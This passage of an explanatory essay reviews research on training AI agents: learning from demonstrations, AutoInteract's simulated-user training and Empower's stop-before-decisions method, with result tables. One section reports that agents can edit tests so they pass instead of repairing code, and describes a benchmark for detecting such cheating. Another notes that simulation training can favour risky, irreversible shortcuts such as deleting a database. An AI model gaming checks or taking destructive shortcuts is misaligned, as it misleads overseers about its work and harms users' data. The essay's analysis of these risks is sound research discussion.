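| Environment | Copying only | Predicting results | Explaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
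| Household tasks | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Using realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In the shopping environment, a model trained by this method on an eighth of the demonstrations beat one trained to copy all of them. The model needed to see the results of its own actions. When it explained the expert's actions without seeing what its own would have led to, its score there fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues think such explanations may contain invented facts.

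They also continued with reinforcement learning in three environments that do have automatic checks. Models that had first learned from their own actions ended up better than those that had only copied demonstrations, and models that had done neither did worst. This suggests that demonstrations followed by practice work well.

For each step of a demonstration, this method records what would have happened after a different action, which an ordinary log doesn't include. A company could do the same with the suggestions that programmers reject. But each trial goes only one step away from the expert's path, so an agent won't learn from it how to recover after ten bad steps. The method also assumes that the expert's action was the better one, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues noticed that when they tried many alternatives, some would have succeeded too.

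### Where automatic checks run out

Much useful work has no test that a program can run. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that spends tens of minutes on internet research that would take a person many hours. A program can check that the links in the agent's report work, but it can't easily check whether the agent missed the most important source.

Li, Jin and colleagues studied another open-ended task, in which Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to design a test for AI research agents. A useful test should be hard but fair. When the agent worked without human direction, its test was much too easy, and another model, Claude Opus 5, scored 98.0 out of 100. Claude scored 83.1 when people gave the agent a one-sentence instruction to test how well agents judge replies to peer reviewers, and 65.9 when they gave it detailed instructions and a chosen set of sources. The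 comparison is rough because the unaided result comes from a single run on a subject the agent picked itself, but it suggests that people still contributed a good deal by deciding what was worth testing and how. According to Fortune, OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Automatic checks aren't enough to make a task learnable. Engineers can test the code that runs a finished model, yet OpenAI's agents failed most often on that code.

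A check can also reward cheating. An agent that can edit the tests may find it easier to change them than to repair the code. If training rewards cheating that nobody detects, the agent will do more of it. Li, Jin and colleagues gave models long records of research agents' work and asked them to find the commands the agents had used to cheat. The best model, again Claude Opus 5, scored 65, where 100 would mean finding every such command with no false alarms.

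Training in simulation can also teach an agent to risk irreversible damage. The software restores everything after each attempt, so an agent that deletes the wrong database loses one reward at most. Suppose a shortcut raises the success rate from 90% to 92%, but once in a thousand runs it destroys something that the tests don't cover. Training would favour the shortcut. In real use, the shortcut gains 20 successful tasks for every accident, so it is worth taking only if an accident does less harm than 20 successful tasks do good. Losing a customer database surely does more. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. Developers can simulate transfers and penalise bad ones, but only for the mistakes they think of.

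Preferences that nobody wrote down are missing from the tests too. In the invented online shop, the agent could make the import faster by deleting the code for the old file format. If no test used that format, reinforcement learning would reward the deletion, and the customer would discover the mistake. Such training lacks evidence like the programmer's objection in a supervised session.

### Agents that practised alone and then met a user

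An agent that has practised only on complete instructions may work poorly with a user who explains the task bit by bit. Li, Jin and colleagues tried to train agents for such users with AutoInteract, a method published in October 2026. It turns a coding task that already has tests into a conversation, in which a model playing the user reveals the requirements gradually, changes some of them or reports a failure. The researchers based these simulated users on the behaviour of real programmers in the SWE-chat collection. The final code has to pass the original tests, which supply the reward.

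They kept a conversation only if the model they wanted to train solved it at most 40% of the time and a stronger model at least 70% of the time. They then compared this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks, in which the agent gets all the instructions at once.

| Model and training | Problems stated all at once | Problems revealed in conversation | Real projects with a simulated user | User's corrections per task |
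|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before | 36.8% | 23.0% | 6.0% | 3.78 |
| 4B, practised alone | 37.1% | 36.7% | 17.0% | 6.73 |
| 4B, AutoInteract | 42.8% | 43.2% | 20.6% | 6.58 |
| 27B, before | 60.9% | 37.2% | 34.9% | 2.91 |
| 27B, practised alone | 61.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% | 2.40 |
| 27B, AutoInteract | 60.8% | 50.6% | 38.5% | 3.44 |

(The last column also counts a user's nudge as a fifth of a correction.)

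Solo practice made the larger model worse at working with a user on real projects, but it made the smaller one much better. The smaller model started out so weak that any improvement in coding probably helped.

The results on real projects, where each model attempted 109 tasks twice, are also uncertain. The 27B model succeeded in 76 of the 218 runs before training, 59 after practising alone and 84 after AutoInteract. The gain of eight could easily be chance, and the drop of 17 might be too. The gain on problems revealed in conversation is much clearer, at 13.4 points for the 27B model. However, the researchers wrote those test conversations around the same kinds of scenario as the training conversations, which favours AutoInteract.

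After AutoInteract, the simulated user had to correct the 27B model more often. At each size, the model that needed the fewest corrections also solved the fewest tasks. The number of corrections is therefore a poor measure of quality by itself, as is the number of takeovers for a self-driving car. Simulated users also tend to be more cooperative and better organised than real ones.

Training with a user present didn't make either model worse at working from complete instructions. The 4B model's score on problems stated all at once rose by 6 points after this training, but barely changed after training alone. The reward depended on whether the finished code passed its tests, regardless of what the user thought of it, which may be why the models didn't come to depend on the user.

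### Learning where to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) argues that training assistants to copy experts or maximise a reward often encourages them to finish tasks themselves when they should leave decisions to the user. For example, a coding assistant may write a long block of code that looks right but contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix.

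Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop. Given a program and a random starting point in it, a language model estimates how likely the following text is. The assistant trains on the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation) < η

With η = 4, the combined probability of the tokens the assistant writes has to stay above 1/16. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. The first three have a combined probability of 0.65, and all four have a combined probability of 0.03. The assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer, who may have to make a real choice there. The method needs no user ratings or tests.

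Eighteen programmers each used two assistants without knowing which was which, and fourteen preferred the one trained with Empower. It made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.08%, while the other made about 333, of which they accepted 6.18%. The Empower assistant therefore gave each person slightly fewer suggestions they accepted, about 17 compared with 21, and far fewer they didn't. People also deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

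The study shows that people value an assistant that stops before a decision that is theirs to make. The other assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens at a time. Because it wasn't trained to work alone, the study doesn't show that such training makes an assistant worse.

An agent working alone has to choose the fourth token itself or look for evidence in the project, and Empower's training gives it no practice at either. Recognising such a choice could still help the agent know when to check something or send a question before going on.
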